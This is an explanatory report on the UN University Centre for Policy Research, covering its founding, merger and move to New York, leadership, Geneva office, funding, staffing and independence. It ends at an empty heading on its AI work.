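# The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research: its history, mandate and place in the UN University

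## What is the Centre for Policy Research, and whom does it answer to?

The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) is a think tank inside the United Nations. It studies policy questions, such as how to prevent armed conflict or reform international finance, for the UN and its member governments. The centre moved its headquarters from Tokyo to New York in 2018 and also has an office in Geneva. It is part of the United Nations University (UNU), a Tokyo-based network of 13 research institutes. Nearly all public information about the centre comes from UNU itself, which is a good source on who reports to whom but a weaker one on how much the centre's work has mattered.

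### The university around it

UNU is a university in a loose sense. The United Nations University's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 678 personnel and only 366 postgraduate students at the end of 2025. The centre offers no formal teaching. UNU's institutes, spread over 12 countries, mostly do research on subjects the UN deals with, from water to public health. The UN General Assembly adopted the university's founding document, the UNU Charter, in 1973. The Charter guarantees academic freedom, so that researchers can publish findings that governments or UN officials may dislike. UNU takes no money from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and the returns on an Endowment Fund.

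The UNU Council, the university's governing board, has 16 members. The UN Secretary-General and the Director-General of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, jointly appoint 12 of them, normally for six years. These 12 serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. The Rector, who heads the university, also has a seat. The Secretary-General, the Director-General and the Executive Director of UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, hold the other three seats by virtue of their office. According to the United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025), the Council decides whether to create new institutes, sets standards for how they operate and approves the two-year budget. It reports to the General Assembly, the UN Economic and Social Council and UNESCO's Executive Board.

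On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly endorsed a merger of UNITAR and the UN System Staff College into a new institute, with a target date of 1 January 2027, the college announced (UNSSC, 2026). The new institute's head will presumably take over UNITAR's seat on the Council.

The Rector, Tshilidzi Marwala of South Africa, is the university's chief academic and administrative officer and holds the UN rank of Under-Secretary-General. Below the Rector, each institute has a director who is responsible for its budget, research and operations, according to the Council's yearly report to the Economic and Social Council (United Nations University, 2025). Institutes also have advisory boards, made up of the Rector, the director and a few appointed members. These boards advise on themes, quality and fundraising, but only the Council can approve a budget.

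### An institute that is also part of headquarters

UNU lists the Centre for Policy Research among its 13 institutes. But in the 2026-2027 budget, it also counts the centre as part of UNU Centre, the university's central administration, which includes the Rector's office.

UNU documents have alternated between describing UNU-CPR as an institute and as part of UNU Centre. In March 2025 the Council told the Economic and Social Council that UNU Centre consisted of offices in Tokyo, Putrajaya (Malaysia), Bonn and Paris, and did not mention UNU-CPR. The December 2025 budget added UNU-CPR to UNU Centre in one paragraph and described it as an institute a few pages later. That budget has separate funds for only 12 of the 13 institutes, because it includes UNU-CPR as a line under UNU Centre. The annual report for 2025, which UNU published in 2026, again listed UNU-CPR among the institutes, headed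 by an executive director, David Passarelli.

The United Nations University also budgeted for its electronic governance unit in Portugal under UNU Centre until the end of 2025, then gave it a separate budget to underline its "independent operational mandate". UNU made no such change for UNU-CPR. The centre seems to function as a research institute while being budgeted as part of headquarters, though UNU does not describe it that way.

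Either way, the centre's executive director reports to the Rector, who answers to the Council, but the budget listing affects how the centre's money can be moved. The Council allows the Rector to move up to 15 per cent of UNU Centre's money to the institutes, and up to 15 per cent from any budget line within UNU Centre. This appears to let the Rector shift part of the policy centre's allocation elsewhere without a new Council decision. For an institute outside UNU Centre, the equivalent power covers only transfers within that institute's own budget.

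Day-to-day administration also ties the centre to headquarters. UNU Administration, in Tokyo and at a service centre in Putrajaya, provides finance, personnel, procurement and travel services to the whole university, prepares the financial statements and deals with the auditors. A computing unit sets security standards and runs shared systems. Most institutes keep some of their own administrative staff, and UNU-CPR has a chief operations officer in New York.

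UNU does not explain whether the centre's executive director has the same powers as the director of an institute outside UNU Centre. The executive director has no standing seat on the Management Group, where senior staff discuss strategy and planning with the Rector. The group normally includes three institute directors in rotation, but UNU does not specify whether the rotation covers a centre that it also counts as headquarters.

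The wider structure may change too. The Secretary-General's reform programme, the UN80 Initiative, includes a proposal to bring the UN Research Institute for Social Development into UNU (Global Issues, *UN unveils bold overhaul of strained humanitarian system*, 2026). UNU left any such reforms out of its 2026-2027 budget because the initiative was still under way. UNU is also setting up new institutes in Bologna and in Kőszeg, Hungary.

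### What the centre may study

Unlike most UNU institutes, which specialise in a subject, UNU-CPR is defined by whom it serves. It describes its task as policy research and capacity building on matters of "strategic interest and importance" to the UN and its members, with priority for urgent problems that need a practical answer. Almost anything on the UN's agenda could qualify. UNU-CPR's *Strategic Priorities 2022-2026* calls this a flexible thematic mandate and describes the centre as partly "demand-driven", meaning that it responds to needs that UN leaders, member states, partners and its own researchers identify.

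The centre regrouped its programmes under three pillars for the years 2022 to 2026. It lists both current and past projects under each pillar, so the pillars include at least some older research. The 2026-2027 budget keeps the same pillars, but what falls under them has changed.

| Pillar | Work in the 2022-2026 priorities | Plans for 2026-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict Prevention and Sustaining Peace | Armed groups, arms flows, sanctions, climate and security, Security Council dynamics | Conflicts that cross borders, the future of peace operations |
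| Equitable Development | Migration in the Global South, modern slavery and trafficking, reform of the UN development system | Reform of international finance, an online tool for designing or reforming international institutions, migration |
| Anticipatory Action and Innovation | Forecasting and foresight, governance of artificial intelligence, support for UN advisory bodies | Support for an envoy on future generations and for the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, governance of artificial intelligence |

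The Equitable Development pillar has changed most. Migration and forced labour dominated its description in the strategic priorities, but its main planned product is now the Global Governance Innovation Platform, an online tool for people who design or reform international bodies. The pillar also accounts for about $1.05 million of the $1.74 million that UNU has budgeted for the centre's three research programmes. A research institute with a fixed subject could not easily change this much in a few years. The drawback of this flexibility is that the centre's agenda follows the UN's, and an outsider will find it hard to tell the centre's research judgements from its clients' requests.

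### Inside the room

UNU-CPR briefs diplomats, publishes proposals and takes commissions from the UN, as an independent think tank can, but it also has official roles inside the UN system. It represents UNU in the High-level Committee on Programmes, where UN organisations coordinate policy. That committee serves the Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations under the Secretary-General. The centre also acts as UNU's "sherpa" for the Board, a diplomatic term for the official who prepares a leader's part in a high-level meeting. The centre argues that this access helps it anticipate what research the UN will need and makes its recommendations more realistic.

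The centre also represents the university in New York, a job that an outside think tank would not have. On 10 June 2025 its chief operations officer, Christina McElwaine, presented the UNU Council's annual report to the Economic and Social Council on the Rector's behalf. *Introduction of Report of the Council of the United Nations University* (McElwaine, 2025), the text of her speech, covered the whole network, from student training in Macau to tax research in Helsinki, and included only one item on the centre itself.

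UNU-CPR says that the academic independence it derives from the Charter "ensures that its research is impartial". This claim seems too strong. A charter can protect researchers from being told what to conclude, but it does less to protect their choice of questions, and the centre says it takes many of its questions from the institution it studies.

### The advisory board on multilateralism

The centre's work for the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism is a well-documented case. In 2020 member states marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a pledge to strengthen global governance and asked Secretary-General António Guterres how to do it. Guterres replied in September 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*. It proposed a Summit of the Future and suggested subjects including climate, international finance, peace, digital space, major risks and the interests of future generations.

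Guterres announced the Board in March 2022 to turn those ideas into concrete suggestions. It had 12 members, all listed in UNU-CPR's *UN Secretary-General Announces Membership of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, co-chaired it. The Board's recommendations would not be binding, but were meant to inform governments before the summit.

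The centre served as the Board's secretariat at the request of the Secretary-General's office. According to UNU-CPR's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), it handled research, administration and logistics, and drafted the Board's report, which was issued in the name of 12 public figures. It also ran a worldwide public consultation, for which the Board's two chairs later praised it in a statement that UNU-CPR published. An outside source, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Advisory Board Offers Recommendations on How to Improve Global Governance*, confirms that the consultation took place.

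In April 2023, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism delivered *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), which UNU published. The report makes proposals under six headings: trust and inclusion, the environment, finance, digital governance, peace, and preparation for future risks. The Board wanted every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also called for a global council on pandemic threats, common principles for governing data, and a timetable for international arrangements on artificial intelligence. UN Geneva's *UN advisory board charts fresh path better global governance* (2023) presented the proposals as an ambitious plan to overhaul the global architecture.

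The centre then promoted the report it had drafted. Through a follow-up project, UNU-CPR published briefs and working papers on the recommendations and set out to organise regional dialogues. It also aimed to help governments, especially those of poorer countries, prepare for the summit negotiations. One stated aim was to prioritise recommendations "where uptake is most likely". This was sensible advocacy, but it makes any later match between the report and the summit's outcome weaker evidence of influence, because the centre deliberately backed the proposals with the best prospects.

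Member states adopted that outcome, the Pact for the Future, by consensus in September 2024, with a Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations attached. The commitments summarised in IISD's *Pact for the Future* include some on data governance, international governance of artificial intelligence and the participation of young people. The Board had made proposals on all three, and on representing future generations.

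UNU-CPR claims that its research "helped shape the Pact's priority areas" and that many of the Pact's actions reflect the Board's recommendations. In its report to the Economic and Social Council, UNU credits the centre with advancing those recommendations and "influencing" both the Pact and the Global Digital Compact. Both claims come from the organisation that did the work. Testing them would mean tracing particular proposals from the Board's report through the drafts of the Pact and checking where else the negotiators could have found them. *Our Common Agenda* is one obvious place, since Guterres had put digital space and future generations on the summit's list of topics before the Board existed.

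The report that the Secretary-General commissioned for the summit probably had some influence on the result, but outside readers did not find the overhaul that the Board had asked for. *The UN Pact for the Future*, from the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, calls the Pact "the lowest common denominator" on which governments could agree. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, gave a similar assessment in *Will the Pact for the Future Advance a Common Global Agenda* (2025), welcoming the Pact but finding it short on commitments to transform global governance. If these assessments are right, the Board more likely influenced which subjects reached the agenda than persuaded governments to accept the deeper reforms it wanted.

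## How did the centre come about, and who has led it?

UNU founded the Centre for Policy Research at its Tokyo headquarters in 2014. In July 2018 it merged the centre with its existing New York office and moved the centre's headquarters there. UNU-CPR's references to a 2018 launch in New York are to the merged body. Three directors have led the centre: Sebastian von Einsiedel in Tokyo, James Cockayne from the merger until mid-2020, and David Passarelli since then.

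### A rector who wanted a think tank

The centre was David Malone's idea. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, appointed him UNU's sixth Rector from 1 March 2013, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints David M. Malone of Canada* (2012). Malone had been a Canadian ambassador to the UN in the early 1990s and had run a New York think tank that studied international organisations. From 2008 to 2013 he headed the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian agency that funds research in developing countries.

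The university Malone took over as Rector was little known in academic circles, according to *A New Rector for UN University and Maybe a New Look* (2012) from PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. UNU's *Strategic Plan 2009–2012* described it as an international community of scholars. Malone wanted it to be more directly useful to the UN, and at first presented this as a return to its original purpose. In UNU-WIDER's *An Interview with David Malone* (2013), he said that the UN had set up UNU as a think tank, with the emphasis on research rather than teaching.

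Ten years later, in the United Nations University's *A Farewell Interview with UNU Rector Dr David M. Malone* (2023), Malone described the same policy as a "major course correction" and said that a policy focus was a big change for UNU. This later description seems more accurate, because Malone would have had little reason to create a new think tank if UNU's institutes had already worked like think tanks.

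Malone also saw a lack of research capacity within the UN itself. Ivanovic and Malone (2023) wrote in a German journal on the UN that most UN bodies have no research department, and that those that had one have lost it to budget cuts. These bodies have to get their evidence from universities, think tanks and other outside institutes.

### The Tokyo years

Malone, the Rector, set up the centre to speed up a "cultural shift" towards the habits of a think tank, as he later wrote in the foreword to UNU-CPR's *Strategy 2019-2021*. He credited von Einsiedel, the founding director, with quickly building a reputation for timely and rigorous work on the UN's main policy debates.

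The centre was supposed to fund itself eventually. To find business, von Einsiedel's team did a good deal of what Malone, the Rector, called future-scanning, which meant looking for issues that UNU could take up early and that would sustain it for the next four or five years. Malone expected funders to follow once the team was known for good work. He also thought that policy research needed different habits from academic research, because a university researcher can take time to add to knowledge, while a think tank has to produce something useful quickly and drop a subject once it is stale.

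Much of the centre's early work was on peace and security. From 2016 to 2018 it led a study of how UN sanctions affect mediation, with the Graduate Institute in Geneva and the Swiss peace foundation swisspeace. It also contributed to a joint UN and World Bank study on preventing violent conflict.

UNU had worked on armed conflict and nuclear non-proliferation long before 2014, and it is unclear how much of that research the new centre took over. Malone's foreword mentions the older work but does not connect it to the centre. UNU started another Tokyo institute the same year, the Institute for the Advanced Study of Sustainability, whose first director concentrated on sustainability, according to UNU's *UNU Selects Dr Shinobu Yamaguchi to Head Its Tokyo Institute*.

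### A second think tank in New York

While von Einsiedel built up the centre in Tokyo, Cockayne was turning UNU's New York office into something similar. The office had existed to represent the university at the UN. Cockayne, an Australian international lawyer, took it over in 2013 after working as a principal legal officer in the Australian Attorney-General's Department, a senior fellow at the International Peace Institute and co-director of a counter-terrorism research centre. Cockayne's best-known book, *Hidden Power*, is about the political strategies of organised crime.

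The New York office provided research for a UN human rights report on digital privacy in 2014. According to the University of Nottingham's *Global leader in tackling modern slavery joins the Rights Lab* (2020), Cockayne conceived and helped to draft the code of ethics that binds the President of the General Assembly. The same article reports that UNU's New York team grew from one person to more than 20 between 2013 and 2018, though that figure may include people who joined through the merger. The Cipher Brief's *James Cockayne* called the office a think tank even before the merger.

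So for about four years UNU had two small policy research teams, one at its own headquarters and one near the UN's. Their records are hard to separate because the 2019 strategy credits earlier projects to UNU-CPR without specifying which team did them. One example is UNU-CPR's support for Rector Malone in 2017, when he chaired the Global Migration Group, which coordinated UN agencies' work on migration. Staff organised panels of academics and coordinated briefing papers for governments working towards the migration compact they adopted in 2018.

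### The merger and the move

UNU merged the two teams in July 2018. Cockayne led the merger and became director of the combined centre. Von Einsiedel moved to Bonn as UNU's Vice-Rector in Europe. Shen Xiaomeng took over that post in August 2020, according to the Vice-Rector's office (UNU-VIE).

UNU said it moved the centre mainly to be closer to the UN. In its account of its first ten years, UNU-CPR said it wanted to be near the Secretariat, other UN agencies and the permanent missions, which are member states' embassies to the UN. Malone wrote that the centre was "even closer" to the major policy debates than it had been in Tokyo.

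In September 2018 UNU invited diplomats, UN officials, researchers, funders and journalists to the Greentree Estate in Manhasset, outside New York City. UNU asked them how the centre could best serve the university's mission from New York, and how it could bring the knowledge of UNU's other institutes into debates at the UN.

The strategy for 2019 to 2021 drew on their advice. The centre would try to become known for new approaches to multilateral policy, build networks of partners around particular problems, and argue publicly for international cooperation where it was useful, without assuming that an international response was always necessary or effective. It also planned to hand successful projects over to partners or let the projects continue independently.

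### Was New York worth it?

The centre soon had evidence of better access. During the centre's first year in New York, the Security Council invited centre staff to give four briefings, on children in armed conflict, transitional justice, sexual violence, and due process in sanctions. The centre also did field research on conflict prevention in Gabon, the Gambia and Nepal with the UN's political affairs department, and was lead author of a study of the UN mission in South Sudan.

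It is harder to say how much of this came from the move. UNU-CPR gives no count of Security Council briefings for the Tokyo years. It reports a fourfold increase in monthly website visitors, but measures this from mid-2017, a year before the merger. The centre had already worked with UN partners on sanctions and conflict prevention by then, and Cockayne's team was already in New York. In 2018, UNU gained a single, larger group of researchers near the people they wrote for.

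An early outside report suggests that moving closer to the UN did not at first make the centre more reluctant to criticise it. Rogers (2018), in *Inside the UN's little-known think tank*, described the New York centre as a source of criticism of the UN. Richard Gowan, a senior fellow there, had become outspoken in the media about the Security Council's failings, and a recent paper had examined the legitimacy of UN sanctions. Malone told Rogers that the centre looked at "self-inflicted" problems in areas such as peacekeeping. The article appeared only five months after the merger, so it is little evidence about the longer term.

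The move also left the centre an ocean away from the Tokyo headquarters, which still supported its small operations team. UNU did not give the cost of the move in either the 2019 strategy or the ten-year account, so readers of those documents cannot compare it with the benefits.

Malone, the Rector, was generally cautious about growth. In the farewell interview, Malone said that nearly everyone else at UNU probably wanted it to expand, and warned that an institution ends up in a "pretty gruesome" position if it overextends itself and then under-delivers. Merging two teams was at least more modest than expanding both.

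### Cockayne's two years

Under Cockayne the merged centre had three programmes: preventing violent conflict, digital technology, and modern slavery and human trafficking. The slavery programme, the most distinctive of the three, was guided by Target 8.7 of the Sustainable Development Goals, under which governments promised to end forced labour, modern slavery and human trafficking by 2030, and child labour by 2025.

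The centre ran Delta 8.7, a website with data on each country's progress towards the target. It was also the secretariat for a commission on what banks and investors could do about slavery. The foreign ministers of Liechtenstein, Australia and the Netherlands had convened the commission with the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus. This work was quite different from the research on sanctions and peacekeeping, because the centre was now running long-term services for a particular field as well as writing for UN officials.

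This work continued for a time after Cockayne's departure. In January 2020 the University of Nottingham announced that Cockayne would join its Rights Lab, a large group of slavery researchers, as a professor. The handover plan was for Cockayne to step down as director on 30 June 2020 but lead Delta 8.7 and the finance project as a senior fellow until mid-2021. Cockayne became Anti-slavery Commissioner for the Australian state of New South Wales in August 2022, for a five-year term, according to the University of Nottingham (2022).

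### An insider takes over

UNU appears to have recruited the next director openly. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organisations, carried an undated advertisement for the post, and the programmes mentioned in it match the centre's work in about 2019. Candidates needed knowledge of the UN, experience of think tanks and strong fundraising skills.

In December 2019, UNU announced the appointment of Passarelli, who already worked at the university. Passarelli joined the centre as director-designate on 1 May 2020 and took charge on 1 July, which allowed two months of overlap with Cockayne.

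Passarelli has a doctorate in international development from Oxford and had spent most of the previous decade in UNU's administration. UNU-CPR's *Meet Our Team* lists Passarelli's posts there as founding head of the Office of Academic Affairs from 2011 to 2013, chief of staff to the Rector from 2013 to 2016, then Executive Officer and secretary of the UNU Council until 2020. Cockayne had come from law and counter-terrorism research. Passarelli's experience in the Rector's office and with the Council probably helped a centre so far from both.

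UNU split the research leadership at the same time. Passarelli became Executive Director, responsible for partnerships and growth and for research on migration, inequality and development. Adam Day, who already oversaw the centre's projects, became Director of Programmes and led the work on conflict prevention, political transitions and the security effects of climate change.

The centre's direction changed gradually. In early 2022 modern slavery was still one of its four main areas of work, but the UNU-CPR priorities for 2022 to 2026 made it part of the development pillar. Global governance became much more prominent. Passarelli led the secretariat of the Secretary-General's advisory board on multilateralism in 2022 and 2023, and now directs a 2025–2027 project on new forms of global governance, according to *David Passarelli*, a biography from ACUNS, an academic association for the study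 of the UN.

Passarelli still holds the post in 2026, and the United Nations University's *UNU Leadership* lists Passarelli among the heads of institutes. The centre now usually calls the post Director rather than Executive Director. The grade also seems to have risen, from D1 in the old advertisement to D2, the higher of the UN's two director grades.

### The Geneva office

In June 2022 the centre opened an office in Geneva with support from the Swiss foreign ministry. According to UNU-CPR's *Leading UN Think Tank to Launch Geneva Presence*, the office was meant to connect the policy communities of New York and Geneva, with a focus on human rights, sustaining peace, justice and migration. Switzerland had already worked with the centre on sanctions, humanitarian action and conflict prevention, and it had an interest in strengthening Geneva as a diplomatic hub. The centre also planned to run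 the advisory board's secretariat from both cities.

Day now heads the Geneva office. The United Nations University's *Adam Day* describes a decade in the UN before Day joined UNU in 2017, including posts in Lebanon and Sudan and one as senior political adviser to the peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Day had also been a litigator in New York and worked unpaid for Guantánamo detainees who were suing former US officials over torture.

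The office has since moved towards science and technology. Day is research lead for the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, and the Geneva publications that UNU-CPR highlights include briefs on deep-sea mining, carbon removal and ways to verify frontier AI models. Two visiting fellows, P.T. Nhean and Morshed Mannan, have joined to work on biosecurity and data governance. UNU-CPR announced that they came through a partnership with the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface.

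Rogers found that the host country's interests often help determine what a UNU institute studies, and the Geneva office may be an example. One of its projects aims to strengthen Geneva's network of scientists and policymakers. Day also argued publicly in April 2026 that candidates for UN Secretary-General should hold dialogues in the city.

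## Who pays for the centre, and who works there?

The centre expects to spend about $6.6 million over 2026 and 2027. Returns on UNU's Endowment Fund will cover a little under half of that. Most of the rest will come in roughly equal parts from the centre's savings and from donors who pay for particular projects. The centre has only three funded UN staff posts and relies mainly on people on other kinds of contract.

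### How UNU raises its money

UNU gets nothing from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions. In the overview of its 2026-2027 budget, UNU gives a total of $119.3 million and predicts a 16.8 per cent fall in project funding. The detailed tables in the same document give $118.3 million and 17.4 per cent. The figures in the tables add up, so they are probably more reliable.

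According to the tables, the Endowment Fund will provide $35.9 million over the two years. Institutional contributions, which come mostly from governments that host UNU institutes, add $32.0 million, and project funding adds $30.5 million. UNU will take another $14.1 million from savings. The remaining $5.8 million comes from overhead charges on projects and from renting out offices and conference rooms in the Tokyo headquarters.

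Project funding is down mainly because large climate projects at UNU's environment institute in Bonn are ending. The final figure may be higher, because UNU budgets only for money that donors have already confirmed. In each of the last four biennia it raised at least 36 per cent more from outside sources than it first estimated. For 2024-2025 the margin was 56 per cent, though this includes a projection for the second half of 2025. The comparison is between first estimates, however, so UNU did start this biennium with less confirmed project money than the last.

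### The Endowment Fund and its spending rule

The Endowment Fund is capital that UNU has raised, largely from host governments, and invested. The UN Secretary-General is legally responsible for looking after it. In 1999 the UNU Council limited each year's withdrawals to 5 per cent of the fund's average market value over five years. UNU budgets for two years at a time, so it applies this as a limit of 10 per cent per biennium.

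Suppose the fund had been worth $400 million for five years. UNU could then withdraw up to $20 million a year, or $40 million over a biennium. If a market crash cut the fund by 25 per cent, to $300 million, the five-year average would fall to $380 million and the annual limit would at first fall by only 5 per cent, to $19 million. If the fund stayed at $300 million, the limit would keep falling for four more years, to $15 million. The rule therefore delays the full effect of a lasting loss, which gives institutes time to adjust.

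UNU currently withdraws 4.5 per cent of the fund a year, less than the 5 per cent the rule allows. It has budgeted $35.9 million for the biennium, which implies an average fund value of about $399 million. Withdrawing the full 5 per cent would have produced about $4 million more over the two years.

UNU distributes the returns according to how much capital each part of the university has in the fund. Institutes without a large endowment depend on their hosts and on project donors, and UNU acknowledges that this leaves them vulnerable when donors change their priorities. The Council has urged caution about creating more institutes unless the host provides a substantial endowment. Italy, for example, has pledged $40 million in capital for the new institute in Bologna and €2.5 million a year in running costs for ten years.

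The centre is not on UNU's list of endowed entities. Its budget is part of UNU Centre's, and it receives $3.0 million of the $14.2 million in endowment income that goes to UNU Centre. Producing $3.0 million at the current withdrawal rate would take about $33 million of capital. The centre therefore gets nearly as much endowment income as Italy's pledge would generate, but apparently as a share of headquarters money rather than as a return on its own capital. That share can change, as it did for 2026-2027, when UNU moved $300,000 of UNU Centre's endowment income to institutes in Tokyo and Accra and the centre's allocation fell by $100,000.

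### The centre's budget

In its strategy for 2019 to 2021, UNU-CPR described its annual budget as "multimillion-dollar". Its core funding came from UNU's central funds, including the endowment, and the centre raised additional money itself. The centre listed 26 recent financial partners but did not say how much each had paid. They included ministries and agencies from nine countries, among them Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom. The list also included four UN bodies, foundations, research institutes and the LGT Group, a private banking firm.

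UNU's budget gives more detail for recent years.

| Millions of US dollars | 2022-2023, actual | 2024-2025, first estimate | 2026-2027, first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment income | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Savings used | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Project funding | 11.14 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| Total spending | 10.73 | 5.18 | 6.64 |

The centre's endowment income has hardly changed, while its project funding has risen and fallen sharply. The first column shows what the centre received, while the other two show only what donors had confirmed when UNU drew up the budget. This difference explains part of the drop after 2023, but probably not all of it. If the centre exceeded its 2026-2027 estimate by 56 per cent, as UNU as a whole did in the previous biennium, it would raise about $2.7 million for projects, a quarter of the 2022-2023 figure. The centre was also unusually busy in 2022-2023 because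 it was running the secretariat of the Secretary-General's advisory board on multilateralism.

Confirmed project funding is up 60 per cent from the first estimate for 2024-2025. UNU attributes the rise to the Global Governance Innovation Platform, the centre's planned online tool.

The centre's savings are a greater worry. UNU expected it to have $1.81 million in uncommitted savings at the end of 2025, and the new budget uses $1.73 million of that to cover what UNU describes as an interim funding gap. Unless the centre underspends or raises more, it will reach 2028 with less than $100,000 in reserve and will need to replace about a quarter of its income. Several other UNU institutes cover their running costs with an institutional contribution from a host government, but the centre's budget includes no such contribution.

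The centre's core funding, the money not tied to a project, is $4.9 million. About $3.5 million of this pays for personnel and $1.3 million for general expenses such as rent, travel and equipment. Only $50,000 is set aside for research activities, as a fund for new ideas. Project donors provide the entire budget of the three research programmes.

Conflict prevention has $471,000 and two people, while Anticipatory Action and Innovation, the programme that includes artificial intelligence, has $222,000 and three people. The second sum comes to $37,000 per person per year, which is too little to employ a researcher in New York or Geneva, so core funding presumably pays at least part of those salaries.

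### Who works at the centre

At the end of 2025, the United Nations University had 678 personnel, according to its annual report. Of these, 159 were UN staff in the professional or general service grades, 228 had personnel service agreements, and 291 were consultants.

A personnel service agreement is UNU's own contract for people it appoints outside the UN staff rules. Holders are not UN officials and do not automatically have officials' legal privileges. They usually work on one project for two to four years and can stay for at most six. In 2021 a General Assembly committee that reviews UN budgets asked UNU to justify its heavy use of these contracts. UNU replied that they were flexible and cost-effective and helped researchers move between the UN and universities. It also reported that about 22 per cent of holders left each year, after an average of 32 months.

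The centre depends on such arrangements more than UNU as a whole does. Service agreements, consultants and UN Volunteers account for 61 per cent of what it spends on people from core funds, compared with 28 per cent across UNU. Its three UN staff posts, the same number as in the previous biennium, will cost $2.15 million over two years, including what project donors pay towards them. That is nearly $360,000 per post per year with benefits, which suggests the posts are senior.

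The 2019 strategy named 17 people. Five worked on modern slavery, five handled operations, finance, events and communications, and the other seven included the director, researchers and project managers. For 2026-2027 UNU assigns nine people to the centre's research programmes, which presumably excludes most of the administrators. The research team therefore looks somewhat smaller than in 2019, but larger than the 2019 team without its modern slavery staff. At least six of the nine must be on something other than a UN staff contract. The centre's website lists fellows and administrators among its experts, so counting those names would overstate the number of researchers.

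Outside academics and students help the centre at little or no cost to it. In May 2025 it had five active affiliation agreements with academics, who write, do joint research or represent it at conferences. UNU values their contribution at about $120,000 over the biennium. Northeastern University in Boston places two students at the centre each autumn and pays their stipends.

Frequent turnover suits a think tank that changes subject often, because the centre can hire for a new project without creating a permanent post. But it probably reduces continuity, since a researcher who leaves after 32 months may have only just come to know the diplomats and officials they write for. The few long-serving senior people, such as Passarelli, Day and McElwaine, must hold much of that knowledge.

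### Can it be independent of the people who pay?

A think tank that takes money from the organisations it advises has a reason not to upset them. The UN's peacekeeping department was among the centre's funders in 2019, and the two had just worked together on a study of the department's own mission in South Sudan. The strategy does not specify who paid for the study, so there is no evidence that the department bought a favourable verdict.

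UNU says that its Charter guarantees academic freedom and that its finances protect that freedom. In its annual report, it credits voluntary contributions and endowment income with enabling "five decades of independent, high-quality research". The endowment gives the centre some protection because it provides $1.5 million a year that no project donor can withdraw, enough to keep a small team employed if a funder takes offence.

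There is also some evidence that the centre can publish criticism without losing its access. In 2017 it published *Fairly Clear Risks*, which argued that a new round of court cases threatened the legitimacy and effectiveness of UN sanctions. Some member states then worked with the centre on its proposals, and in June 2019 it briefed the Security Council, which imposes the sanctions.

The endowment does less to protect the choice of subject. Core funding can keep a researcher employed, but programme budgets come entirely from project donors, so a study that no donor wants can be funded only from the $50,000 innovation fund. People whose contracts depend on projects also have a personal interest in winning the next grant. This pressure can lead researchers to decide that some proposals are not worth writing, even if nobody interferes with their findings.

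The endowment also does not make the centre independent of the UN's leadership, and it protects the centre less from an unhappy Secretary-General than from an unhappy donor government. The Secretary-General is responsible for the fund and jointly appoints most of the Council that approves UNU's budget, and the Secretary-General's office is one of the centre's closest partners. There is no sign that a Secretary-General has used this position to influence the centre's research.

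Outsiders could judge the problem better if UNU published donors and amounts for each institute. Its annual report lists contributions only for the university as a whole. These came to $39.8 million in 2025, including $27.7 million from governments and the European Union. Germany gave the most, at $8.9 million. UN bodies gave about $4.5 million, roughly a ninth of the total, including $73,271 from the political affairs department. UNU as a whole does not seem to depend heavily on other parts of the UN for money, but the proportion could be very different at the centre, which works with them more closely than most UNU institutes do.

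### What the auditors check

The UN Board of Auditors examines UNU's accounts each year and gave its 2024 financial statements an unqualified opinion, meaning it found them fairly presented. The board made 11 recommendations: eight to UNU Administration, two to the Rector's office and one to the global health institute in Kuala Lumpur. By August 2025 UNU had asked the auditors to close seven and was still working on four. The board addressed none to the centre, though the centre relies on UNU Administration, which received most of them.

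An audit of this kind shows that UNU keeps proper accounts, but not whether a policy paper was sound or whether anyone used it. The centre said in 2019 that it evaluated its projects during and after the work, and reported in detail to donors and partners. Those reports may be useful to them, but a centre assessing its own work for its funders has an interest in judging it favourably.

### What UN80 could change

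The Secretary-General launched the UN80 Initiative in March 2025 to make the UN system cheaper and less fragmented. The heads of UNU and UNITAR jointly led one of its seven review groups, which covered training and research. UNITAR's *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Sixty-Sixth Session of the Board of Trustees* (2026) describes the resulting plan, under which UNITAR would lead the UN's training work and UNU its research, with a joint body to coordinate them.

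The training side has moved faster. In September, the General Assembly endorsed merging UNITAR and the UN System Staff College (UNSSC) into the UN Institute for Capability and Learning Innovation, according to UNSSC. The merger will cut staffing by 26 per cent and save up to $7 million, according to Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026).

IISD's *UNSG Briefs Member States on UN80 Structural Programmatic Changes* reports that Guterres presented the proposed transfer of the UN Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD) to UNU, and stressed that governments would ultimately decide the initiative's direction. UNITAR's research might also move one day. Its executive director told the board in November 2025 that the institute would keep its research mandate for now but explore further integration with UNU and others.

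These plans could affect the centre, though none would abolish or merge it. UNRISD works on social policy and inequality, close to the centre's Equitable Development programme, so bringing it into UNU could give the centre a partner or a competitor for grants. If UNU becomes the UN's main research body, its representatives in New York will probably have more coordinating to do, and the centre does most of that work. UNU has not said whether more money would come with the extra work.

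The UN's wider cash shortage may affect the centre sooner. UNU says it is not directly affected, but warns that host governments could cut their support. Another risk is that the UN departments that commission the centre's research depend on the regular budget. As they lose staff, they may want more outside analysis but have less money to pay for it.

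## How did AI reach its agenda, and how does its work differ from UNU Macau's?

The centre came to AI through UNU's New York office, which took up the subject in 2018 after several years of work on digital privacy and cyber security. The centre now mainly studies how governments should regulate AI together and what UN leaders need to know about it. UNU Macau, a separate and much older institute, builds AI tools, trains people to use them and studies how digital technology affects development. UNU also plans an institute in Bologna that will work only on AI and could take over some of what the other two do.

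### From privacy to AI

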